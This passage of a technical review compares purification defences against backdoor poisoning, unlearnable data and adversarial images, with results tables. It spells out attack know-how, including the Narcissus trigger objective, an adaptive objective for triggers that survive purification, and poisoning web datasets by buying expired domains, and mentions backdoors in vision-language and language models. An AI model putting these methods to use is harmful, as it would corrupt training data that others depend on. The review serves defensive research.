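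NAPPure keeps all three terms and searches for the warp, blur or patch along with the clean image. It did much better in most of the tests, but the defender had to specify which kind of alteration to look for. A version that covered all four kinds at once correctly classified 37% of warped traffic signs and 25% of warped CIFAR-10 images.

Like Hill and colleagues' test-time results, these figures do not apply directly to poisoning, where the attacker usually must choose an alteration without knowing the purifier. *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022) points out that the best-known warping backdoor, WaNet, originally assumed an attacker who controlled the training and could poison part of every batch. WaNet was less successful when the attacker could only alter 10% of the images before training, which is closer to the firm's situation.

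There is also direct evidence that purification can stop patches and warps in a training set. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images poisoned, Zhou and colleagues' DataElixir cut the success rate of a small-patch backdoor to 0.7% and that of WaNet, a warping attack, to 1.0%. A competing filter left WaNet at 88%, so the attack was a serious one in this test. DataElixir adds much more noise than Bhat and colleagues' purifier. Each of its five rounds applies 150 diffusion steps, which on the usual schedule add noise of about 59 levels. Its label correction may also have helped.

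Zhou and colleagues also tried DataElixir with outside data. When its diffusion model was trained only on celebrity faces, five attacks on CIFAR-10, including the small patch but no warps, succeeded between 0.6% and 1.4% of the time. With a model trained on ImageNet, DataElixir stopped WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, but Tiny ImageNet's pictures come from ImageNet, so that test is weak evidence about outside data. It is therefore unknown how well a purifier trained on outside images would remove warps from a training set, or how it would handle patches covering a large part of the picture.

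### Ordinary objects and wrong labels

An attacker could also use an ordinary object as the trigger, such as a pair of sunglasses in photographs of faces. Neither Bhat and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested such a trigger, so what follows is inferred from how purifiers work. A purifier removes what looks unnatural, but sunglasses are common in public photographs of faces, so a purifier trained on those photographs would tend to preserve them. One trained on flowers might blur the sunglasses, but it would probably blur other unfamiliar features as well. A purifier cannot learn from any outside data that this particular object is a trigger.

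The nearest available test is in *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), which compares attacks that blend a faint cartoon character into each image with attacks that blend in random noise. Its defence blurs an image at test time and then restores it with a large pretrained image generator, guided by an automatic description of the original. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the noise attack succeeded 0.3% of the time after cleaning and the cartoon attack 6.1%, even though the cartoon made up only 10% of the blended image and the noise 20%. The results on traffic signs were similar, at 0.2% and 5.3%.

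However, recognisable content is not always harder to remove. When Yu and colleagues ran DataElixir at test time on Imagenette, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the noise and only 1.3% of the time with the cartoon. They explain that DataElixir leaves an image unchanged if it fails to detect an attack, so it may have missed the noise. The cartoon was also spread over the whole picture, which makes it a poor substitute for a real object in a scene.

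Wrong labels cause a different problem, because purification leaves them in place. If the sticker on a frog labelled "truck" disappears completely, what remains is a mislabelled frog, which does little harm in small numbers. If a trace of the sticker remains, it is the only thing in the picture that fits the label, so training strongly pushes the classifier to learn it. A clean-label poison creates no such pressure, because the truck in the picture already explains the label. Purification alone should therefore protect less well against wrongly labelled poisons than against clean-label ones.

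Zhou and colleagues' experiments fit this expectation. Their procedure for working out the correct labels lowered the small-patch backdoor's success rate by 63 percentage points compared with a baseline strategy. It also produced a cleaned CIFAR-10 set in which about 98% of the labels were correct.

An attacker could also poison the data without a trigger. In the luggage example, the attacker might add several photographs of the chosen bag labelled "safe". The photographs would be genuine and unaltered, so a purifier would have nothing to remove. This too is an inference, but it follows directly from how purifiers work, since they change only pixels. Checking the labels by eye is more promising against this attack.

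### Data made unlearnable on purpose

Purification also undoes much of the effect of availability attacks. In Bhat and colleagues' NTGA test, accuracy rose from 11% to 85% with the energy-based purifier and to 83% with diffusion. Dolatabadi and colleagues' AVATAR, which uses a diffusion model trained on clean CIFAR-10, reached 86%, so there was little sign that training the other two purifiers on outside data put them at a disadvantage. Simple methods also did well, with conversion to grey reaching 81% and JPEG 79%.

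The energy-based purifier works against NTGA, which alters every training image, but fails against Narcissus, which alters only a tenth of them. This is probably because a backdoor attacker adds the full pattern to test images, which can trigger whatever the classifier learned from any remnant in the training set. Nobody adds the NTGA pattern to test images, so a remnant of it only interferes with training.

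*Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared defences against eight such attacks on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy was 16% with no defence, 83% with JPEG and 85% with AVATAR. AVATAR's lowest accuracy across the eight attacks was 72%, on one that changes a single pixel to an extreme value. Against an attack that adds smooth blocks of colour, its accuracy was 81% when the blocks were faint, but 42% when they were four times as strong. Both results suggest that diffusion removes fine, faint detail best. A smooth pattern looks more like ordinary lighting or background, and a strong one stands out above the noise.

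Their own method averaged 90%, and 86% against the stronger colour blocks. It uses no outside data and instead trains a compression network on the altered images. The alterations within each class are so regular that the network can learn to predict and subtract them. When an attack has this much structure, the target data can be more useful than clean public images.

Artists can protect their pictures in a similar way with tools such as Glaze and Mist, which add faint alterations meant to stop an image generator from imitating their style. A purifier cannot distinguish these alterations from an attacker's. Bhat and colleagues say they avoided extensive tests on availability attacks for this reason, as it was unclear whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

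The DiffPure tests described earlier showed that such protections can be fragile. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 2,100 image-editing tasks. Purifiers trained only on public data brought the quality of the edits much closer to what unprotected images allow. An owner must design the alteration against one model before publishing the picture, and cannot control which models others use on it. Once someone removes the alteration, the picture stays unprotected.

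In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a further weakness in publicly available protection tools. Someone with a few unprotected pictures of the same kind can use the tool's own output to learn how to undo its protection, without a large public dataset. They advise providers of such tools not to rely on a single layer of defence.

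## When attackers poison or exploit the public data

Attackers can download the same public images as the firm and use them to design better poisons, as in the Narcissus attack. They can also tamper with the images so that a purifier trained on them learns to leave the poison in place.

### How Narcissus uses public data

A Narcissus attacker controls some images of one class and knows little about the rest of the training set. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system trained on photographs uploaded by many people. One user can alter their own photographs but can't see anyone else's, and may not know who else the system will learn to recognise. That user can still collect other faces from the web.

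The attacker first trains a stand-in classifier f on the public images, then briefly on examples of the chosen class t. Next comes a search for one faint pattern δ that minimises

$$\sum_{x \in D_t} L\bigl(f(x+\delta),\,t\bigr),$$

where D_t is the attacker's examples of class t and L is the stand-in's classification error. These images already belong to class t, so the search finds whatever makes a truck look even more like a truck to the network.

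Most other clean-label attacks need examples from several classes because they imitate images from another class. Narcissus instead pushes images deeper into their own class. Zeng and colleagues argue that the direction of this push depends mainly on where the class's own examples lie, and much less on the other classes.

Their experiments support this. When they trained the stand-in on public images alone and used the class examples only to compute the pattern, the success rate of 25 poisons on CIFAR-10 fell only from 97% to 86%. None of the five other clean-label attacks they tested exceeded 6% success. The stand-in didn't need to match the victim's architecture either. Success stayed between 82% and 100% across nine pairings of three network designs. On PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs, three poisons among 12,454 images gave a 99.9% success rate.

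Networks trained on different photographs evidently learn many of the same features, so a pattern that strongly activates a class in one network often does so in another. It is less certain that this holds when the public data is very different from the private data, because the public sets tested here included classes similar to the attacked ones. The attack on CIFAR-10 targeted birds, and its public set, Tiny ImageNet, contains geese, storks, penguins and albatrosses. The attack on Tiny ImageNet targeted bullfrogs, and its public set, Caltech-256, has a frog class. A stand-in network trained only on furniture would be a harder test of whether these patterns transfer.

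Purifying images stops the standard attack and lowers accuracy by about two points. This is an exception to Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that any attempt to remove such a trigger would damage accuracy first. They based that conclusion on defences that alter a trained network, one of which began erasing real features of the classes before it had fully removed the trigger. Inside a network the trigger resembles a feature of the class, but in the pixels it is a faint, intricate pattern unlike anything in a natural photograph.

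### Purifiers trained on poisoned images

The other danger is that the purifier's own training images contain the trigger. Bhat and colleagues tested an extreme case where every image in the purifier's training set carried the Narcissus trigger for its class. They then used the purifier on a victim's training set poisoned with Narcissus in the usual way. Each cell gives the average attack success rate, with the worst class in brackets, followed by natural accuracy, all in per cent.

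| Poison in the purifier's training images | Energy-based, attack at 8 | Diffusion, attack at 8 | Energy-based, attack at 16 | Diffusion, attack at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 (2.8) / 91.4 | 2.6 (13) / 91.5 | 8.7 (23) / 88.2 | 4.6 (13) / 90.3 |
| Bound of 8 | 1.6 (2.9) / 91.1 | 1.7 (2.9) / 89.0 | 5.4 (12) / 87.6 | 4.8 (11) / 85.2 |
| Bound of 16 | 1.3 (3.4) / 90.8 | 1.6 (2.8) / 88.0 | 17.7 (44) / 85.6 | 2.9 (6.1) / 83.7 |

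Both purifiers worked as well against the attack at a bound of 8 as if they had been trained on clean images. Protection clearly weakened only when the energy-based purifier was trained on images poisoned at a bound of 16 and the attack was equally strong. The average in that case was 17.7%, but results varied so much between classes (a standard deviation of 14.6 points) that the size of the effect is uncertain. The diffusion purifier still blocked attacks, but natural accuracy fell from 90.3% to 83.7%.

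These victim models appear to have been trained from scratch. Pooladzandi and colleagues also tested victim models fine-tuned from a pretrained network, and there the energy-based defence failed even at a bound of 8. They compared three purifiers, one trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, one on fully poisoned CIFAR-10, and one on 70,000 clean ImageNet images and 20,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The table gives average attack success, with the worst class in brackets.

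| Poisoned share of the victim's data | Clean CIFAR-10 | Poisoned CIFAR-10 | Clean ImageNet, poisoned CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 (5.2) | 4.5 (24) | 4.3 (21) |
| 2.5% | 1.6 (4.8) | 7.9 (40) | 6.0 (29) |
| 10% | 2.0 (6.0) | 3.7 (16) | 11.8 (67) |

The bottom right cell is the most worrying for a firm that combines several sources. In that setting, adding 20,000 poisoned images to the ImageNet images raised the worst-class figure from 3.9% to 67%, although the average suggests that most classes fared much better.

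### Why a purifier might keep a trigger

A purifier learns what is normal from its training images, so if a trigger is common in them, the purifier learns to treat it as normal. The simplified energy function from earlier can show how quickly this could happen.

Let z be the amount of trigger in an image, from 0 for none to 1 for full strength, and let a share q of the public images carry it. The average amount is then q. The variance is 0.0025, the natural variation along the steep direction in the earlier example, plus q(1−q) from the poisoned images. Suppose the purifier learns a single basin with that centre and width. If it starts from a fully poisoned image and takes T steps of size s, the amount left is

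$$z_T = q + (1-q)\left(1-\frac{s}{0.0025+q(1-q)}\right)^{T}.$$

With the earlier step size of 0.00005 and 150 steps, this gives:

| Share of public images with the trigger | Trigger left after purification |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 12% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 10% | 93% |

Poisoned images shift the bottom of the basin and flatten its sides, so the purifier corrects the trigger less strongly. If every public image carried the same trigger, the purifier would add it to clean images.

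The calculation predicts far worse protection than real purifiers provide. In the tests with fully poisoned data, each class's trigger was present in about 10% of the images, yet victim models trained from scratch were safe at a bound of 8. A real network may learn the broad structure of images long before it learns a faint pattern. A pattern twice as strong would be easier to learn, which is consistent with the energy-based purifier's failure at a bound of 16.

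A similar argument applies to diffusion models. In training, the network has to restore each noisy image to its original, so if the original contains a trigger, the network has to restore the trigger too. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) exploited this in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* to attack purifiers that clean test images. They computed a pattern that misleads classifiers, then trained a diffusion model with the ordinary restoration objective on both clean images and images containing the pattern. The model still cleaned other inputs normally, but it let the pattern through, and accuracy on images with the pattern fell by over 80% after purification. In the main version of the attack, the attacker trains the model. They also describe a version in which the attacker only adds patterned images to the data on which a victim fine-tunes a clean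 model.

This makes Bhat and colleagues' diffusion result surprising, because training on the strongest triggers reduced attack success. The purifier may have learned a mixture of all ten triggers and left traces of it on images of every class. The trigger would then no longer distinguish the attacker's class from the others, and the classifier would lose accuracy because it trained on marked images and was tested on unmarked ones. Measuring how much of each trigger appears in purified clean images would test this explanation.

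### Tampering with public datasets

An attacker is unlikely to control every image the firm downloads. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much control an attacker could buy. Many large datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses.

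At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Older lists contain more expired domains. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, from 2021, and 0.61% of FaceScrub, a set of faces from 2014. New lists are also vulnerable, because they take so long to collect that some domains expire before publication. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already control 0.1% of it for $1,000. Carlini and colleagues monitored domains they had bought and counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs of real attacks on two of the datasets and found none.

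If the firm drew 70,000 images at random from a list in which 0.01% were tampered with, it would get about seven tampered images. The basin calculation suggests that so few would make no difference, and the smallest poisoned share in the tests above was 22%. But the firm would probably search the captions for trucks and frogs instead of drawing at random. An attacker can also choose domains by caption, so the tampered share of the firm's images could be higher than 0.01%.

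For some models, the number of poisoned examples also seems to matter more than their share. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of it, and trained a model that matches images with text. The model misclassified the image they had chosen in 60% of trials. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) cites a finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents can manipulate a language model regardless of its size. It is unknown whether purifiers are equally sensitive. Training them on sets in which 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of the images are poisoned would test this.

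The firm may not be able to detect tampering from the quality of its generative model. Mohus and colleagues changed how often two features occur together without changing how often each one occurs. Suppose half the people in a set of portraits wear glasses and half smile, independently, so that a quarter do both. An attacker could raise the shares who do both and who do neither to 35% each while keeping each feature at half, which would raise the correlation from 0 to 0.4. Mohus and colleagues trained two image generators on data altered this way, and the generators reproduced the false association with a comparable Fréchet Inception Distance. They did not test purifiers, but their result is a reason not to use that score as a check for poison.

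Cryptographic hashes offer better protection against tampering after publication. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file is altered. If the list includes a hash for every image, the firm can reject any download that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues originally studied adopted such checks. However, three image lists released in 2023, after the first version of their paper, had no hashes. FaceScrub and PubFig have hashes, but nearly all of their download tools ignore them. Hash checks also reject images that have changed harmlessly, such as when a website resizes its pictures.

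A matching hash shows only that the image is unchanged since it was collected, so it can't detect poison that was already there. A firm can reduce that risk by choosing an old, fixed archive. CINIC-10 dates from 2018 and comes as a single file, so an attacker who targets the firm today cannot go back and alter it. The firm would also need to train the purifier itself, or get it from someone it trusts, because a clean dataset doesn't protect against a backdoor in a ready-made model.

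Text collections have a related weakness. Many language datasets use Wikipedia's official snapshots, which copy the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, and the edit stays in the snapshot even though volunteers usually revert malicious edits on the site within minutes. Carlini and colleagues recommend copying pages in random order, or waiting before including new edits in a snapshot so that moderators have time to revert them.

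### Attackers who know about the purifier

None of the tests in the PureEBM and PureGen papers includes a poison designed to survive purification. In some tests, which Pooladzandi and colleagues call "white-box" attacks, the attacker has full knowledge of the victim's pretrained network but does not take the purifier into account. The tests with more poisons or a higher bound make the attack stronger without adapting it to the defence.

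Pooladzandi and colleagues argue that attackers would find it difficult to adapt because the Langevin updates are chaotic. Two nearly identical images drift apart exponentially, so an attacker would struggle to calculate how a small change to the poison affects the purified result. They measured this drift and found that chaotic behaviour begins at the noise level they use. They did not try to build an attack that overcomes this chaos.

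The argument has a gap, because the attacker does not need to predict the exact result. A purifier has to preserve the differences between trucks and frogs, or the classifier could not learn from its output. Some patterns therefore survive reliably in spite of the chaos, and an attacker can look for a trigger among them. With Ψ for the randomised purifier, the attacker's aim would be to minimise

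$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}\sum_{x\in D_t} L\bigl(f(\Psi(x+\delta)),\,t\bigr),$$

which is the Narcissus objective with purification added and averaged over many runs.

Public training data makes the purifier easier to attack. An attacker has to guess what a purifier learned from private images, but if the firm uses the ImageNet part of CINIC-10 and published code, the attacker can train a close copy and test attacks on it.

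Smooth triggers may survive purification, since purifiers are best at removing fine detail. Zeng and colleagues built a smooth trigger to evade a detector that looks for fine detail. The detector caught every standard Narcissus poison but only 59% of the smooth ones. The smooth trigger succeeded 90% of the time, although the attacker needed 400 poisons rather than 25. Nobody has reported testing it against Bhat and colleagues' purifiers.

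The attacker can also amplify the trigger at test time. The original Narcissus attack did this, but Bhat and colleagues' tests did not. A classifier that has learned a weak association from what remains of the poison might not respond to the trigger at normal strength but might respond at three times that strength.

A convincing test would give the attacker the purifier's code, training images and number of steps, and let the attacker optimise the trigger through a copy of the purifier. It would include smooth and amplified triggers, and report results for the worst class as well as the average. The testers would also need to show that their attack succeeds almost every time when they raise the perturbation bound far enough. If it doesn't, a low success rate at 8 or 16 is weak evidence that the defence works. They should also test JPEG compression against an attack adapted to it, to show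 whether the learned model protects better than JPEG when the attacker knows which defence is used.

Running such a test with one trigger for each of the ten classes would take less than a day once the triggers exist, because purifying CIFAR-10 with the energy-based model and training a classifier on the result takes under two hours on Bhat and colleagues' hardware. Hong and colleagues' certificate does cover attackers who know the defence, but only for changes much smaller than the poisons in these experiments.

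## Cleaning inputs at test time

If the firm has already trained its classifier, it can put a purifier in front of it and clean each photograph as it arrives. In most of the earlier experiments, the classifier trained on purified images and could learn to cope with the purifier's distortions. A finished classifier has never seen a purified image, so any distortion reaches it directly. With f for the classifier, P for the purifier, x for a clean image and δ for the attacker's alteration, the defence needs

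$$f(P(x+\delta)) = f(x).$$

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) explain in *NADD* that purification rests on the assumption that purified images come from the same distribution as the classifier's training data. A purifier trained on outside data may violate this assumption by pulling images towards a different distribution.

Someone who poisons a training set must alter the data before the victim trains, whereas an attacker at test time can alter a picture after the firm has installed its defence, and can practise on a copy of the purifier. The usual measure of the defender's success is robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly. This measure means little unless we know whether the attacker took the purifier into account, which usually requires computing gradients through it.

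### Purifiers trained on other photographs

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) reported an early test with outside data in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained the Neural Representation Purifier on 25,000 MS-COCO photographs of everyday scenes and used it to protect ImageNet classifiers. They altered each photograph to change its features in a fixed network as much as possible, then trained the purifier to restore both features and pixels, which required no labels. However, the fixed network had been trained on ImageNet, so the defence was not wholly independent of the target data.

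In the main tests, the attacker computed alterations on other ImageNet classifiers, with a bound of 16 and no gradients through the purifier. The strongest attack succeeded 32% of the time against the purifier, compared with 74% to 85% against seven earlier ways of processing the input, including JPEG compression. The purifier lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 97.8% to 95.6%.

Naseer and colleagues also let the attacker train a similar purifier on the same data and use approximate gradients through it, but not through the real purifier. Depending on the similar purifier's design, this attack succeeded 16% or 19% of the time against one of the protected classifiers, compared with 18% for a comparable attack that ignored the defence. Knowing the defence should help an attacker, so the informed attack was probably too weak to show how robust the purifier was.

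*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) made a more direct comparison by swapping the training data of three purifiers. DiffPure is the diffusion purifier mentioned earlier. DISCO and MAEP instead learn from pairs of attacked and clean images to turn the attacked image into the clean one. The attacks had a bound of 8 and did not use gradients through any purifier. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

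| Classifier's data | Purifier | Purifier trained on the same dataset | Purifier trained on the other CIFAR dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.8 / 0 | |
| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 89.6 / 89.5 | 94.5 / 69.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | DISCO | 89.3 / 85.3 | 89.8 / 87.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | MAEP | 92.3 / 88.7 | 91.6 / 84.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 81.7 / 0 | |
| CIFAR-100 | DiffPure | 62.0 / 61.2 | 81.0 / 40.0 |
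| CIFAR-100 | DISCO | 69.8 / 76.9 | 72.5 / 69.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | MAEP | 73.7 / 76.2 | 75.4 / 68.8 |

DiffPure lost about 20 points of robust accuracy on both targets when trained on outside data. The other two defences lost at most eight points, and DISCO gained two on CIFAR-10. Chen and Lu conclude that diffusion purifiers transfer poorly even between closely related datasets.

DiffPure's natural accuracy makes this conclusion less certain. With outside data, it rose almost to the level of an undefended classifier, although a mismatched purifier should damage ordinary images more. Bhat and colleagues saw the reverse when they cleaned training sets, where distant outside data lowered accuracy and left protection intact. DiffPure's purifiers trained on outside data may have run at a gentler setting and changed the images less. The suspiciously round figures also suggest that there were few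 test images.

The strongest evidence for outside data comes from a test with a larger difference between datasets. Chen and Lu trained MAEP on CIFAR-10's small images and used it to clean inputs to an ImageNet classifier. Against attacks with a bound of 4, again without gradients through the purifier, robust accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 73.9% when MAEP was trained on ImageNet itself. Natural accuracy was 77.8% and 78.0% respectively. MAEP works on patches of two by two pixels, so it may mostly learn how neighbouring pixels fit together, which varies less between datasets than the objects do.

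A mismatch can also arise when the subject of the images stays the same. Chen and Lu recoloured ImageNet photographs to match the colour styles of 20 other images, and diffusion purifiers lost about twice as much accuracy as MAEP. They argue that classifiers usually train on randomly recoloured images, so they learn to tolerate odd colours. Diffusion models usually train without this recolouring and tend to shift the colours back towards those in their training data.

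### Removing triggers from incoming images

A test-time purifier can also protect a classifier that already has a backdoor, by removing the trigger from incoming images. *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) proposes ZIP for firms that can only send images to a model and read its outputs. ZIP blurs each image to break up any trigger, then uses a ready-made diffusion model to fill in the lost detail. At each step, it adjusts the restored image so that blurring it would give roughly the same result as blurring the input.

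Their analysis shows what this leaves behind. If A is the blurring operation, A† enlarges the result back to full size, and p is the trigger, the output is

$$\hat{x} = x + A^{\dagger}A\,p + e,$$

where x is the ideal clean image and e is an error that blurring would remove completely. The trigger is therefore still present in blurred form. On Imagenette, averaging blocks of two by two pixels left an attack that blends a pattern into the whole image with a 26% success rate. Blocks of four by four cut it to 8%. Larger blocks of eight by eight brought almost no further protection, but natural accuracy fell from 81% to 71%.

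ZIP reduced the average success rate of three attacks from at least 89% to between 6% and 9% on each of three datasets. On traffic signs, it lowered natural accuracy by less than one percentage point. In these tests, all the triggers were fixed and the attacker took no gradients through the purifier.

In their 2026 SemPurify paper, Yu and colleagues retested ZIP and other purifiers without clean examples from the target dataset. SemPurify used a ready-made restoration network with no further training on the target data. The table averages results over five attacks, which again used fixed triggers and no gradients through the purifier. Each cell gives, in per cent, natural accuracy, attack success and the share of triggered images that the classifier labelled correctly.

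| Purifier | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 / 100 / 10 | 98 / 100 / 6 | 86 / 90 / 19 |
| ZIP | 76 / 3 / 72 | 81 / 7 / 75 | 81 / 7 / 79 |
| SampDetox | 78 / 1 / 74 | 52 / 5 / 47 | 86 / 29 / 59 |
| DataElixir | 89 / 1 / 69 | 95 / 14 / 34 | 86 / 34 / 56 |
| SemPurify | 86 / 1 / 85 | 91 / 2 / 86 | 84 / 3 / 83 |

Traffic signs are the most specialised of the targets tested, and ZIP, SampDetox and SemPurify all lost the most natural accuracy on them. SampDetox, which adds weak noise everywhere and stronger noise to areas suspected of containing a trigger, lost 46 points. Low resolution cannot fully explain this, because SampDetox lost only 11 points on CIFAR-10 images of the same size. Accuracy may drop more on signs because many of the 43 classes differ only in a digit or a small symbol, which a purifier can easily redraw wrongly. It could also drop because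 signs are unlike the purifiers' training data, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

ZIP's results also depend heavily on its settings. On the three attacks that both teams tested, ZIP lowered accuracy on traffic signs by 12 points in the retest, compared with one point originally, but it also stopped more attacks. The retest apparently used stronger purification. A firm with no clean examples and no known triggers would struggle to choose between the two settings. None of these experiments included medical scans, which differ more from ordinary photographs than traffic signs do.

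Cleaning at test time also adds computing time for every image the classifier receives. On an A100 processor, SemPurify took half a second per Imagenette image, SampDetox 12 seconds and DataElixir 15.

### Models that describe images in words

Vision-language models answer questions about images, so a purifier has to preserve more than the main object. *CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) argues that ready-made diffusion models cannot do this reliably without fine-tuning. It fine-tunes InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images according to written instructions, on pairs of attacked and clean images with the instruction to remove the adversarial noise.

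The claim about ready-made models rests on comparing image features before and after the editor, InstructPix2Pix, was fine-tuned. Before fine-tuning, the features of images it cleaned were about as similar to those of the clean originals (0.50) as to those of the attacked versions (0.48). Afterwards, the similarities were 0.84 and 0.34. But InstructPix2Pix was built for edits such as changing a picture's style, so its failure without fine-tuning is weak evidence about diffusion models designed to purify images.

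Zhu and colleagues' comparison with DiffPure is more useful, because DiffPure was designed as a purifier and they ran it with its standard ImageNet settings. The table gives the percentage of questions about attacked images that three models answered correctly. The fine-tuned purifier was trained on an attack not listed there, and Zhu and colleagues report no attack that used gradients through either purifier.

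| Model and attack | No defence | DiffPure | Fine-tuned purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, VLAttack | 50 | 45 | 59 |
| BLIP, BSA | 62 | 50 | 64 |
| BLIP, Transfer | 54 | 75 | 89 |
| BLIP-2, Transfer | 37 | 36 | 39 |
| MiniGPT-4, Transfer | 67 | 77 | 75 |

VLAttack and BSA are designed only to make the answer wrong, and DiffPure did more harm than good against them. The Transfer attack is designed to make the model give a particular description. It succeeded 77% to 98% of the time without a defence and never with either purifier, so fine-tuning did not improve protection against forced descriptions. Fine-tuning mainly preserved the picture better. On unattacked images, a score of how well captions matched fell by 10% to 17% with DiffPure and by 4% to 6% with the fine-tuned model.

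Other results favour purifiers without any such tuning. Yu and colleagues tested SemPurify on a backdoored version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, attack success fell from 98% to 0.2%, and natural accuracy fell by less than one point. On photographs of pets, attack success fell from 99% to 3%, and natural accuracy fell by 2.6 points. The attacker took no gradients through the purifier. CLIP also only had to choose from a list of classes, a task that probably tolerates small distortions better than answering open questions does.

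The type of trigger also matters. *BadToken* (2025) presents a backdoor that makes LLaVA, another vision-language model, change specific words in its answers, such as calling two dogs "cats". ZIP restored the images well, but the backdoor still worked, especially when the trigger was a patch. This is consistent with ZIP's formula, because blurring a solid patch leaves much of it in place. The test also used fixed triggers and no gradients through the purifier.

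### When the attacker optimises through the purifier

As with a poison designed to survive purification, the attacker includes the purifier in the objective, here by maximising the classifier's error L(f(P(x + δ)), y), where y is the correct label. The gradient for this search is

$$\nabla_x L\bigl(f(P(x)),y\bigr) = J_P(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=P(x)},$$

where J_P records how much each pixel of the output responds to each pixel of the input.

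The simplified energy model shows why this helps. After 150 steps, purification shrinks the pattern to 4.8% of its original size along the steep direction and 86% along the flat one, and backpropagating through the purifier shrinks the gradient by the same factors. If the classifier is equally sensitive to both patterns, the attacker's gradient is about 18 times as large along the flat direction. The attacker therefore shifts the alteration there, where most of it will survive purification.

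*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure and tested it against attacks that used full gradients through the purifier. It outperformed the defences of the time, often by a large margin. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lee and Kim later defeated it with a better attack. On ImageNet, with a bound of 4, DiffPure's robust accuracy under gradients through the purifier was 38.7%. Chen and Lu list 67.1% for the same purifier and bound under attacks that ignore the purifier. The set-ups differed in other ways, but the difference in attacks probably explains much of the 28-point gap.

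Räber and colleagues ran a similar test on image compressors. The one they studied most, CRDR, compresses an image and then rebuilds it with realistic invented detail. When the attacker ignored the compressor, an ImageNet classifier kept about 60% robust accuracy at a bound of 4, close to its natural accuracy of 62%. The next table shows the results when the attacker used gradients through the compressor, for increasing numbers of attack steps.

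| Attack steps | Robust accuracy, bound of 4 (%) | Robust accuracy, bound of 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.1 | 24.4 |
| 50 | 23.3 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 8.9 |
| 400 | 19.2 | 6.5 |

A ten-step attack would have overstated the defence's robustness by almost a factor of two. Attackers need many steps, and for a randomised purifier they must also average over several runs, so slow purifiers tend to be tested with weak attacks. Räber and colleagues report that Lee and Kim's improved diffusion purifier takes over an hour to process 100 images, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR.

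Even gradients taken through the purifier can be misleading. Another compressor, Hyperprior, appeared highly robust, with 79% accuracy after 400 attack steps. When Räber and colleagues replaced its gradients with random numbers, the result hardly changed, so the gradients had carried no useful information. They then trained a second network to imitate the compressor and used its gradients for the attack, while still running the real compressor forwards. Accuracy fell to 1%. This problem, called gradient masking, makes a defence's robustness hard to measure but does not increase it.

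CRDR's realistic setting held up better than its less realistic one, at 19% compared with 8% after 400 steps at a bound of 4. Räber and colleagues think the invented detail helps to hide the alteration, while the realism keeps the image familiar to the classifier. If so, public photographs that look unlike the target data could weaken both effects. They also tried CRDR on 11 classifiers that had already trained on attacked images or been hardened in other ways, and it lowered the accuracy of all of them.

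Nguyen and colleagues report a record robust accuracy of only 44.2% on ImageNet, at a bound of 4, against an attack that takes gradients through the purifier. Their method adds more noise than DiffPure, then steers the result into a ring around the input, near enough to keep the subject but far enough away to remove the alteration. It takes about one second per image. This is the figure to compare with the much higher ones for outside data, because none of the cross-dataset tests described here took gradients through the actual purifier. Repeating Chen and Lu's swap with such an attack would show how much of the transfer remains.

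Purification is more promising against backdoors than against alterations tailored to each image. If a firm picks its purifier after the attacker has planted the trigger, the attacker can't design the trigger to survive that purifier unless they guessed which public one the firm would use.

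## Repairing a backdoored model with outside data

Suppose the firm buys a trained classifier, and the seller won't release the training images. The firm then has no training set to purify, so if the classifier has a backdoor, the only permanent fix is to change its weights. This is model repair, which papers often call "backdoor purification" even though it doesn't change any images. Most methods train the model a little further on a small set of trusted images, called the auxiliary dataset.

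A firm without trusted target images might use public ones. Training a purifier on public photographs reduced accuracy only slightly when they showed the same classes as the target data, because only the purifier was trained on them. Repair usually involves training the backdoored model itself on the public images, and its accuracy can fall by more than ten percentage points.

### What each method asks of the auxiliary dataset

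| Method | How it removes the backdoor | Images it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Continues ordinary training on trusted images | Labelled |
| I-BAU, SAU | Search for a pattern that fools the model, then train the model to ignore it | Labelled |
| Fine-Pruning | Switches off neurons that stay quiet on clean images, then fine-tunes | Labelled |
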